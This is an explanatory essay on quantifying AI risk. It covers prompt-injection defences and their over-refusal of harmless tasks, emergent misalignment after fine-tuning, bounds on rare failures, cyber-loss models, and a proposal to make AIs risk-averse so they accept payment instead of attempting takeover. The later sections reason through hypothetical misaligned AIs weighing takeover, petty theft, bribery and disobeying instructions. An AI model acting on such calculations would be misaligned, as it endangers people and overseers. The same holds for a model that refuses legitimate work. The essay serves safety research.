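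The evidence comes from Li and Zhao's earlier experiment, *The Autonomy Tax* (2026). Its "base" models are ordinary chat models that already refuse many harmful requests, so the experiment tests the effect of training them further. Of 289 attacks, the base Llama-3-8B refused 82.7%, the version trained with the StruQ defence refused 37.4%, and the version trained with the SecAlign defence refused 26.7%. The base Mistral-7B refused only 12.8%. StruQ raised this to 18.0%, and SecAlign lowered it to 6.6%.

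The Llama result comes from 289 attacks that the researchers chose because defended models had failed on them. They picked 160 because a base model refused them and a defended model complied, and the other 129 because they had succeeded against several defended models. This selection biases the comparison of refusal rates against the defended model. The result shows that some attacks work only on the defended model, but not that the defended model is less safe on the attacks it will actually meet. The paper says that the set isn't meant to estimate overall performance.

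The later paper also says that the defended model carries out the deletion 78% of the time across such attacks, but that is the success rate of one category of attack, again within the selected set. It doesn't fit the overall result either. The printed success rates for StruQ's three categories are 68%, 78% and 86%, all higher than the 62.6% overall success rate implied by a refusal rate of 37.4%.

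A third defence, Meta SecAlign, gives a fairer comparison. The paper lists it with the selected attacks, but its false-refusal rates of 0.2% and 0.6% are impossible with the 61 harmless prompts in that set, so the figures probably come from a larger set of 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks. When the attacks arrived as ordinary user messages, the defended model refused 68.0% of them, fewer than the base model's 79.6%. This was not the defence's intended use, because Meta SecAlign trains the model to distrust text in a separate channel for outside data. With the attacks in that channel, the defended model refused 79.6%, the same as the base model.

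Li and Zhao think that the defended models learned to react to words such as "ignore" and "override" instead of to the danger. The models would then miss attacks that lack those words and mistake harmless manuals that contain them for attacks. Llama with StruQ refused 70.5% of the harmless technical texts, although the researchers had also selected these texts to be difficult.

There is stronger evidence that the training makes models worse at ordinary work, because the 97 harmless tasks came from an existing benchmark, with some suspicious-sounding phrases added. SecAlign reduced task completion from 86.6% to 63.9% on Llama and from 50.5% to 1.0% on Mistral.

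Li and Zhao conclude that developers should use a check outside the model to limit what an agent is permitted to do. The harm in deleting an account depends on whether the user authorised it, which the model often can't tell from the text. This argument is plausible whether or not defended models are less safe on average.

### Raising a risk and hiding one

An intervention raises a risk in some context if the rate of harm there is higher than it would have been without the intervention. It hides a risk if the test result improves more than the model's behaviour in use does. Most of the good chat examples in the GPT-4o experiment lowered the risk in both contexts and hid part of the remaining risk. Inoculation raised a risk because it led models to claim to be Hitler in response to the inoculation prompt, which models without it never did.

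*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes another increase, which followed fine-tuning on examples that were all appropriate in their own context. A developer checking each example would therefore have found none to remove. The models carried the same behaviour into contexts where it was wrong, and their rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% after.

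Averages can hide increases like this. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many fine-tuned models with the models they came from. In many categories of behaviour, the differences between fine-tuned models were larger than the average change, so the average change could be small even if some models had become much worse.

A hidden risk can increase total harm even when the model itself has become safer, because the test result affects whether the developer releases it. Suppose 5% of a model's use looks like coding. After training on insecure code alone, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary prompts and 65% of coding ones, so a million answers would include about 222,500 misaligned ones. With the 20% mixture, the rate was 22.3% on coding prompts. If we assume for simplicity that it was zero elsewhere, a million answers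 would include about 11,150 misaligned ones, a twentieth as many.

But a developer who saw a 20% failure rate in the standard test would probably not release the first model, and then it would do no harm at all. The second model passes the same test. If d is the chance of release and r the average rate of misaligned answers in use, the change from the first model to the second increases expected harm when

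d₂ × r₂ > d₁ × r₁

If r₁ is 20 times r₂ and the second model is certain to be released, this holds when the first had less than a 5% chance of release. If the developer would have released either model, releasing the safer one prevents more than 200,000 bad answers. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of release and the harm from whatever people would use instead.

The increase depends on the developer not knowing about the 22.3%. Someone who suspects which training data is bad can write test prompts that resemble it, as Dubiński and colleagues did with a single instruction about Python strings. They think a developer without that knowledge is unlikely to guess the right cue, and even with the right cue a small test can miss rare behaviour.

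## Putting a number on catastrophe

Researchers can measure attack success or misaligned answers by running a model many times and counting. They can't measure the probability of catastrophe, P(L > T), this way because it concerns what happens to a whole society over years that can't be rerun. That probability depends on the model, but also on who has access to it, what they attempt, and how well everyone else has prepared. Some of the events people fear most, such as losing control of an AI system, also have no past cases to count.

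The probability of catastrophe also excludes any harm below the threshold T. If T is several million deaths, a technology can regularly cause accidents that kill a thousand people each and still have a zero probability of catastrophe.

### Probability with and without severity

Official definitions of risk usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. The EU's AI Act defines risk this way, and the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, uses nearly the same definition. So does ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard on safety, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). ISO 31000, a more general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones.

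The word "combine" doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. Suppose one hazard has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people, and another has a 0.01% chance of killing a billion. Multiplying probability by deaths gives an expected 100,000 deaths for each. If we compare only the probability of catastrophe, which hazard ranks higher depends on T, the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe. If T is 5 million, the first hazard is 100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but if T is 800 million, only the second can cause one.

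The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also doesn't set a single rule. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers can express risk as a score such as "moderate", a matrix of likelihood and impact, or a range of percentages paired with a range of damages in euros.

AI companies rarely commit to a number for either the probability or the severity of the harm they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted each company to state the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no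 measurable condition. The scores cover only what the companies published, so some may have stricter limits internally.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a model gets through 10,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p) to the power of 10,000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/10,000

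A model that fails more than 3 times in 10,000 uses, on average, would fail at least once in more than 95% of 10,000-use tests. Even a rate of 3 in 10,000 means about 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show whether it is. A model that fails once in a million uses, on average, would pass this test 99% of the time and would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next million uses.

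After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so it shrinks slowly. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) holds up this standard as an example for AI. Confirming it through test flights alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

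Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduce the chance of harm, and that testing is one step among many. They criticise arguments for releasing an AI system that rest mainly on the developer having found nothing wrong with it. Designing for safety throughout development is sound advice, but it is hard to follow for language models because training determines most of their behaviour and nobody can inspect it as an engineer inspects a wing.

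The bound also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 trials are 100 rewordings each of 100 questions, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. A test with no failures also doesn't bound the failure rate on inputs unlike those tested. The fine-tuned models that misbehaved mainly on code-like prompts could have passed a long test of ordinary questions.

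### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Recording each trial as a pass or a failure loses information. A model that refuses a dangerous request might comply once in 50 attempts or once in a billion, and a single refusal looks the same in both cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, and uses differences in this probability to predict failures that a test was too small to include.

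1. Collect a sample of queries like those users will send, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. For n queries in use, extend the line to S = 1/n. This gives a score of ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

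The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, log S is nearly linear in the score. If this linear relationship holds, −log p for the most dangerous query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

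Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of about 3 in 100,000 (10⁻⁴·⁵). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability is 10⁻³·⁴ among 10,000 queries and 10⁻²·⁵, or about 3 in 1,000, among 100,000. An attacker could get a query with that last probability to work in an afternoon.

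The same line gives the chance of at least one bad answer when each of n queries gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one query succeeds can be high even if each query is very unlikely to succeed. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of success, it is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value.

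Across all the sample sizes tested, including samples of only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. The straight-line method was still better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

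Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In three out of four cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would pass 50%.

The forecasts extended over at most three powers of ten, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but nobody has checked, and a line through ten points could easily be wrong when extended that far. They also assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, but attackers have a strong incentive to send different ones. The method also forecasts harmful answers, most of which don't lead to a catastrophe.

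### From a hacking benchmark to dollars

To get from a model's abilities to actual damage, someone has to estimate everything in between. Murray and colleagues propose six steps.

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
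3. Estimate these factors for a world without AI.
4. Choose an indicator of AI ability, such as the hardest task a model can solve in a hacking benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with that ability.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, multiply them, and repeat many times to get a distribution of yearly losses.

The same group applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). In one scenario, a gang of about ten criminals exploits unpatched software to break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copies their data, encrypts their systems and demands a ransom.

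The estimate of the number of gangs starts from an assumed 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by larger operations. That falls to 10 after successive guesses about how many are gangs of this size, attack companies of this size, both copy and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, including getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and gaining administrator rights (70%), and comes to 6.4%. The damage is $650,000 for recovery plus a 30% chance of paying a ransom that averages $550,000.

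| Factor | Without AI | With AI as of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million |
| Product | $102 million | $258 million |

The values in the last column come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers prompted to answer as five different security experts. The column multiplies the model's most likely values for each factor, as the baseline does. Murray and colleagues instead report the peak of the simulated distribution, $103 million, which makes it look as if AI had changed nothing from the baseline of $102 million. The two figures aren't comparable, because the peak of a lopsided distribution can be far below the product of the most likely inputs.

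Neither total is precise. The simulation's 5th and 95th percentiles are $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range. Some of the baseline inputs also conflict. The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between an estimate of what a gang could manage (150) and two estimates calculated from the number of successful attacks (350 and 400). Those two use a 10% success rate. With the model's rate of 6.4%, they would be about 550 and 625, and a higher compromise figure would raise the total in proportion. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The main value of the exercise so far is that outsiders can find such problems.

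Even a perfect version of this model would give an expected yearly loss, not the probability of catastrophe. The difference hardly matters for ransomware, because the baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year, so the loss in one year should usually be fairly close to the average. But an event that causes a trillion dollars of damage once in a thousand years averages a billion dollars a year, even though the damage in nearly every year is zero.

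The 200-fold range reflects uncertainty about the average, not variation from year to year, so it doesn't cover this problem. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates risks with fat tails, and recommend modelling those separately. The method also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to how often attacks succeed, although a higher success rate would attract more gangs. If both rise together, the expected loss is higher than the product of their averages.

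### Asking experts

The ransomware scenario is also the only one of the nine for which human experts gave estimates. Nine of the 43 specialists the researchers approached gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. They expected AI to raise losses by much more than the language model's simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

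Some human answers were odd as well. One specialist gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. These experts study a crime with years of records, so we have little reason to expect more consistent estimates of events that have never happened.

Survey estimates of the chance of catastrophe depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked other researchers how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely than the first. Many respondents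 also gave estimates well above the 5% median. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The choice of experts matters even more. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. The median estimates that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were 12% and 2.1%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. These estimates predate most of the recent progress in AI, and forecasters may well give different ones now.

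### Stories for insurers to price

A survey question names an outcome and leaves each respondent to imagine how it comes about. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a group of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat with new scenarios.

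The precedent is terrorism insurance. Under a US programme, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered in that area.

For the calculation, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which events arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a random loss. With λ events per year and a loss Z for each, the chance of at least one loss above T within t years is

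1 − exp(−λ × t × P(Z > T))

If a type of serious AI incident happens once every 50 years on average, and one in 100 of those incidents passes the threshold, the chance of one that severe within 30 years is about 0.6%. To use the formula, the underwriters would have to supply how often something goes wrong and how the losses are distributed when it does. A single probability of catastrophe combines the two, so people who agree on that probability may still disagree about both frequency and severity.

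Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which seems wise, since someone who has spent weeks on a story is likely to find it plausible. They also expect the detail to restrain exaggerated fears, because spelling out every step gives an underwriter more to object to. But each added detail also makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, so the underwriter has to price the whole class of similar events rather than the one on that street corner in Atlanta.

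The hardest problem is events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when people can't list all the outcomes. Writing more scenarios moves some events out of the last group but never empties it, so a total over the known scenarios leaves out an unknown amount of risk.

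### Is it all guesswork?

Critics can fairly say that most of these numbers are guesses. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than it is, especially when people use it to compare very different risks or allocate money.

The usual reply is that a company that releases a model has already judged the risk acceptable, and putting that judgement into numbers lets others challenge it. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction that AI will increase cybercrime losses tenfold is easy to check against the next few years of records, whereas a "significant" increase in cybercrime is hard to refute. In a small test of whether reviewers merely approve what they receive, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

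This reply is much stronger for ransomware than for catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade and another gives 0.1%. The first is then giving a 90% chance of a safe decade and the second 99.9%, so a safe decade would shift the odds between them by only about a tenth and do little to settle who was right. People can check the intermediate steps, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions or how much it helps a novice follow them, and that is the best reason to split the estimate up.

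Another objection is that if severity has no upper limit, a tiny probability of a huge loss can outweigh everything else. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10¹⁵ lives, a number someone might reach by counting future generations, comes to a million expected deaths. A far-fetched scenario can then rank above a likely one just because it describes a larger disaster.

One response is to cap the loss. If only people alive today count, the most that anyone can lose is about 8 billion lives, and a one in a billion chance of that adds eight expected deaths. Many people reject this cap because it gives future generations no weight. Another response is that larger disasters should be less likely, but the expected total then depends on how quickly the probability falls. If a loss ten times as large is exactly ten times less likely, every tenfold range of losses adds the same amount, so the total grows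 without limit as larger losses are included. If it is 20 times less likely, each range adds half as much as the one before, and the total is twice what the first range adds. Nobody has data on which of these is closer to the truth for AI.

The average loss can be infinite, but a probability of catastrophe can't exceed 1, however bad the outcome. CVaR, here the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, is infinite whenever the overall average is. However, a single probability treats a catastrophe that kills 10 million people the same as one that kills 8 billion. Reporting the probability at several thresholds, as the forecasting tournament did for extinction and for the death of a tenth of humanity, recovers some of the information about severity.

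### What the other measures could contribute

The other measures in AI safety describe a system's behaviour, so they can supply at most one factor in an estimate of catastrophic risk.

| Measure | What it could supply | What someone would also have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Rater disagreement | Very little | That raters would notice a step towards catastrophe |
| Share of episodes over a cost budget | How often something starts to go wrong | The number of episodes, and the chance that a breach spreads |
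| Worst loss over a set of attacks | Whether an attacker can get a harmful answer | How many people try, with which attacks, and what they can do with the answer |
| CVaR | A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe | That the loss is in the same unit as T, and that the cases include possible catastrophes |

The ceiling in the last row follows from the definition of CVaR. If losses can't be negative and CVaR is below T, then

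P(L > T) ≤ α × CVaR_α(L) / T

Every case above T must lie within the worst share α, and too many such cases would push that share's average above its actual value. System B from the first section had a CVaR at 10% of 50 and a catastrophe threshold of 400, so the ceiling on its probability of catastrophe is 0.1 × 50/400, or 1.25%, compared with a true probability of 1%. But a tester who drew 100 cases from B might well miss the one bad case and calculate a ceiling of zero. The calculated ceiling is only as reliable as the sample, and no sample of robot episodes or chatbot answers contains a catastrophe.

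A natural estimate of the risk from attacks on a chat model multiplies the number of people who try, the chance that each gets a usable answer, and the chance that the answer leads to mass harm. Halving the attack success rate doesn't necessarily halve the total, because attackers can try again. Suppose each attempt works 2% of the time, independently of the others. Someone who makes 500 attempts almost certainly succeeds at least once. If a defence cuts the rate to 1%, that person still has a 99.3% chance of succeeding. The same defence halves the risk from people who try only once, so its effect depends on how persistent the dangerous attackers are, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

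The other factors may also change. A company could respond to a lower attack success rate by releasing a model more widely or connecting it to more sensitive systems. Some writers argue that safety work could raise the probability of catastrophe in several ways, including this one.

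## Making AIs averse to gambles over resources

The chance that an AI tries to seize control depends partly on which gambles it is willing to take. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers train AIs to value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the one before. They hope that such an AI would prefer a likely small payment to an uncertain takeover, even if it had goals its developers never intended. The AI would be risk-averse about its own resources, but the purpose is to make catastrophe for people less likely.

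Without risk aversion, the payment would have to be enormous. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate. It values a 50% chance of controlling the universe as much as half the universe for certain, so people would have to offer it more than half to give up that chance. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, they would have to offer about 98%.

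### The price of cooperation

A utility function assigns a number to each level of wealth, and the AI chooses the option with the highest average number. Forethought recommends

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α determines how quickly extra money loses its value. At α = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $500 has 0.993, and the whole universe has just under 1.

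Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. "Constant" means that the AI's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices, so it doesn't take more risk as it gets richer. Adding w₀ dollars to every outcome multiplies every exponential term by the same factor, exp(−αw₀), which leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. Trainers can therefore tell which choice is correct without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns. The exponential value from the first section ranks gambles identically if β = α.

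Suppose a takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. If the AI cooperates, it expects a 51% chance of receiving x dollars and a 49% chance of receiving nothing. At α = 0.01, it cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.50

which means that exp(−0.01x) must be less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51. Taking logarithms gives

x > 100 × log(51) ≈ 393.18

so $394 is enough. More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful takeover, the AI cooperates when

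x > (1/α) × log(p/(p − q))

The price rises slowly as p falls toward q. With q at 50%, it is about $81 if p is 90% and $622 if p is 50.1%. If p is no higher than q, no payment is enough.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. Forethought suggests paying tens or even thousands of times more, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may deserve payment. Small sums could also buy useful work. If a task would reduce the AI's chance of takeover from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe to do it, but the example AI would accept $1.99.

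### From takeover to petty theft

Some risk aversion can make takeover unattractive to an AI, but Forethought points out that too much can make the AI less safe. Suppose an AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The table gives the average utility of each option.

| α | 50% chance of takeover | 51% chance of $394 | 99% chance of stealing $10 | Choice |
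|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.166 | 0.010 | Takeover |
| 0.01 | 0.5000 | 0.5001 | 0.094 | Cooperate |
| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.390 | Cooperate |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.626 | Steal |

The switch to theft comes at an α of about 0.07. By then $394 is worth almost the maximum utility of 1, so cooperating is worth about 0.51. Stealing is worth more than that when

0.99 × (1 − exp(−10α)) > 0.51

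which holds for α above 0.072. A larger payment wouldn't help, because the utility of cooperating can't exceed the chance of payment. At α = 0.1, the AI steals the $10 unless it thinks payment is at least 63% likely, whatever the amount.

As α rises, the probability of catastrophe can fall while small violations become more frequent. Most people would accept some petty theft to avoid a takeover. But the utility function depends only on what the AI gains, so the AI might do a great deal of damage to others to get its $10.

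An α below 0.07 doesn't rule out theft either, because that threshold applies only to a theft of $10. With α at 0.01 and the same offer of $394, the AI would take a 99% chance of stealing anything above about $70. A designer could avoid this by making the AI less risk-averse and paying it more. At α = 0.000001, only thefts above about $700,000 would tempt the AI, but the designer would have to pay it $3.93 million to cooperate, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks this could be affordable for a very capable AI, whose daily work would be worth much more.

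### Catastrophes as the AI sees them

CARA limits the utility of gains but not the disutility of losses. At α = 0.01, a loss of 2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain can have a utility above 1. Forethought gives the example of an AI that wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones, and can do either for a dollar per paperclip. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones.

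Such an AI might attempt a takeover to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear unless the AI is in control. A takeover attempt that succeeds half the time would cut this chance to 10%. Cooperating leaves the chance at 20%, but if the AI is paid, it can use $394 to make 394 blue paperclips, which at this α removes 98% of the loss in utility. If the chance of payment is 51%, the chance that the catastrophe happens and the AI is not paid is only 9.8%. The AI therefore cooperates, though by a narrow margin.

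A catastrophe could remove this margin by making payment less likely, for instance by killing the people who were going to pay. In this example, the AI would rebel if its chance of being paid during a catastrophe fell below about half. It could avoid the problem by spending its money before the catastrophe, but only if that spending still counted towards its goal afterwards.

The fear of losses could also make an AI disobey instructions. An AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. Forethought adds that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Payment helps here too. If the AI expects to receive and spend its pay in a share s of catastrophes, it will follow instructions that multiply the risk by up to about

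1/(1 − s)

That is a factor of 2 when s is 50% and 10 when s is 90%. But an instruction that raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million multiplies it by 1,000, so the AI would have to be 99.9% sure of payment. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this problem isn't completely solved. They advise companies not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, and they expect CARA to work better in AIs that value following instructions and rules.

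Takeover might also appeal to a risk-averse AI because it makes the future more predictable. Even a small purchase can change whom people meet and which children are born, and so eventually how many paperclips the world makes. An AI in control could prevent such surprises. Forethought tests this objection by adding a random number of paperclips, drawn from the same distribution, to every outcome except a successful takeover. If success would produce 1,000 paperclips, the necessary payment rises from enough for 392.95 paperclips to at most enough for 393.18, however wide the distribution. The increase is tiny because the randomness also makes a failed takeover worse, and takeovers fail half the time.

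### Waiting for better odds

No payment will stop an AI that is more confident of taking over than of getting paid. In the discussion of *Risk Averse AIs* on the forum LessWrong, Thornley gives the example of an AI whose $800 salary has a utility of 0.9997. If it were certain of being paid, it would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. If it thought it had only a 51% chance of being paid, that threshold would fall to about 51%. The AI's trust in people therefore matters much more than the size of the payment.

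Forethought replies that less powerful AIs will probably come first. People could pay those AIs to reveal their real goals, find security flaws and help align their successors. But one commenter in the LessWrong discussion worries that risk-averse AIs will take deals, or do nothing, until a takeover is likely to succeed. A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover earlier and fail, which the commenter thinks would alarm people far more than an AI confessing for money.

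Thornley answers that even a risk-neutral AI would need some real chance of success before it tried, perhaps more than 1%, and that companies might explain away a failed attempt. He suggests a safer way to get evidence. Anyone with access to the AI could give it money, tell it to donate to a particular charity, and promise not to punish it for doing something else. A misaligned AI would spend the money on its own goal. The test works only if the AI believes the promise. The commenter would still prefer risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones overall, but warns that developers might keep retraining any model that accepts a deal until they get one that doesn't. That could select for worse motives.

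Alex Mallen, another participant, argues that risk aversion conflicts with good motives, since an AI that wanted to solve alignment or run a company well would have to take some risks with resources. Thornley compares the AI to a hedge fund trader who is cautious with their own money but takes risks with the fund's because their bonus rewards those risks. He presents risk aversion as a failsafe in case developers fail to give the AI good goals. Mallen is more sympathetic to that version and thinks it could be a good backup when misalignment is very likely, the AI has less than about an 80% chance of taking over, and developers can't pause.

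Mallen also fears that outsiders could bribe such an AI. Forethought notes that the AI would prefer a developer's offer of $394 with a 51% chance of delivery to an outsider's offer of the whole universe with a 50% chance. But it would also prefer a 52% chance of $400 to a 51% chance of any sum, so an outsider it trusted slightly more than the developer could bribe it cheaply. Thornley expects developers to be more credible because they can build a record of paying, and because the AI may suspect that an outsider's offer is a test.

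### How today's models gamble

Ordinary safety training already affects risk attitudes. In a study of 50 language models, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion. But the newest models are mostly close to risk-neutral, according to *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). In one test, models chose between a sure number of game tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the paper counts as perfect neutrality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context than most recent models.

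You can't identify the kind of AI Forethought wants from a gamble this small. If a token were worth a dollar, an AI with α = 0.01 would value the gamble at $9.50, almost exactly the value GPT-5.6 gave it. The difference becomes obvious only with larger prizes. The same AI would take a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100, and would value a 50% chance of a million dollars at only about $69.

### From small gambles to vast ones

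Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so its caution has to carry over from training on smaller choices. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. Before training, it chose the safe "cooperate" option 2% of the time. This rose to about 70% with training on worked answers, 52% with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% with a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity.

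This is a large change, but the best models still made the wrong choice about 30% of the time. An AI with a 70% chance of cooperating at each of ten independent opportunities would have a 3% chance of cooperating at all ten. If the errors instead cluster in certain kinds of question, the total risk depends on how often those questions arise. The choices were also hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do with a real opportunity. Zhang, Thornley and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Risk Averse AIs*, Thornley says he is unsure whether it could work for a superintelligent AI.

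Forethought also suggests training with real money. One version leaves ordinary reinforcement learning as it is, but pays the AI according to its reward. For an AI that starts with nothing and earns a single reward r between 0 and 1, the simplest payment rule is

payment = −(1/α) × log(1 − r)

At α = 0.01, a reward of 0.5 pays $69 and a reward of 0.9 pays $230. The rule makes the utility of the payment equal to r, so the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest average utility. An AI that was risk-neutral about money would pursue the large payments too often, and training would correct it. But an AI that cared only about reward and ignored the money would perform just as well, so good performance wouldn't show that payments could buy its cooperation.

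### Training a cautious character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. (Thornley is an author of this paper too.)

1. They wrote a short description of the character in the first person, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and set α at 0.01.
2. They put the description in the prompt of a frozen copy of the model.
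3. The model in training answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions without seeing the description.
4. Training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of the copy.

The resulting models did about as well on multiple-choice gambles as models trained on that format. When the researchers changed the format, the best versions of two Qwen models made the choice that fits α = 0.01 in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the original format. However, choosing the best of 12 versions makes the method look better than it is, and the method had no such advantage on two Gemma models.

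The larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question near the point where an AI with α = 0.01 would switch choices. This kind of error could lead an otherwise cooperative AI to steal small amounts, but the model had no opportunity to steal in the experiment.

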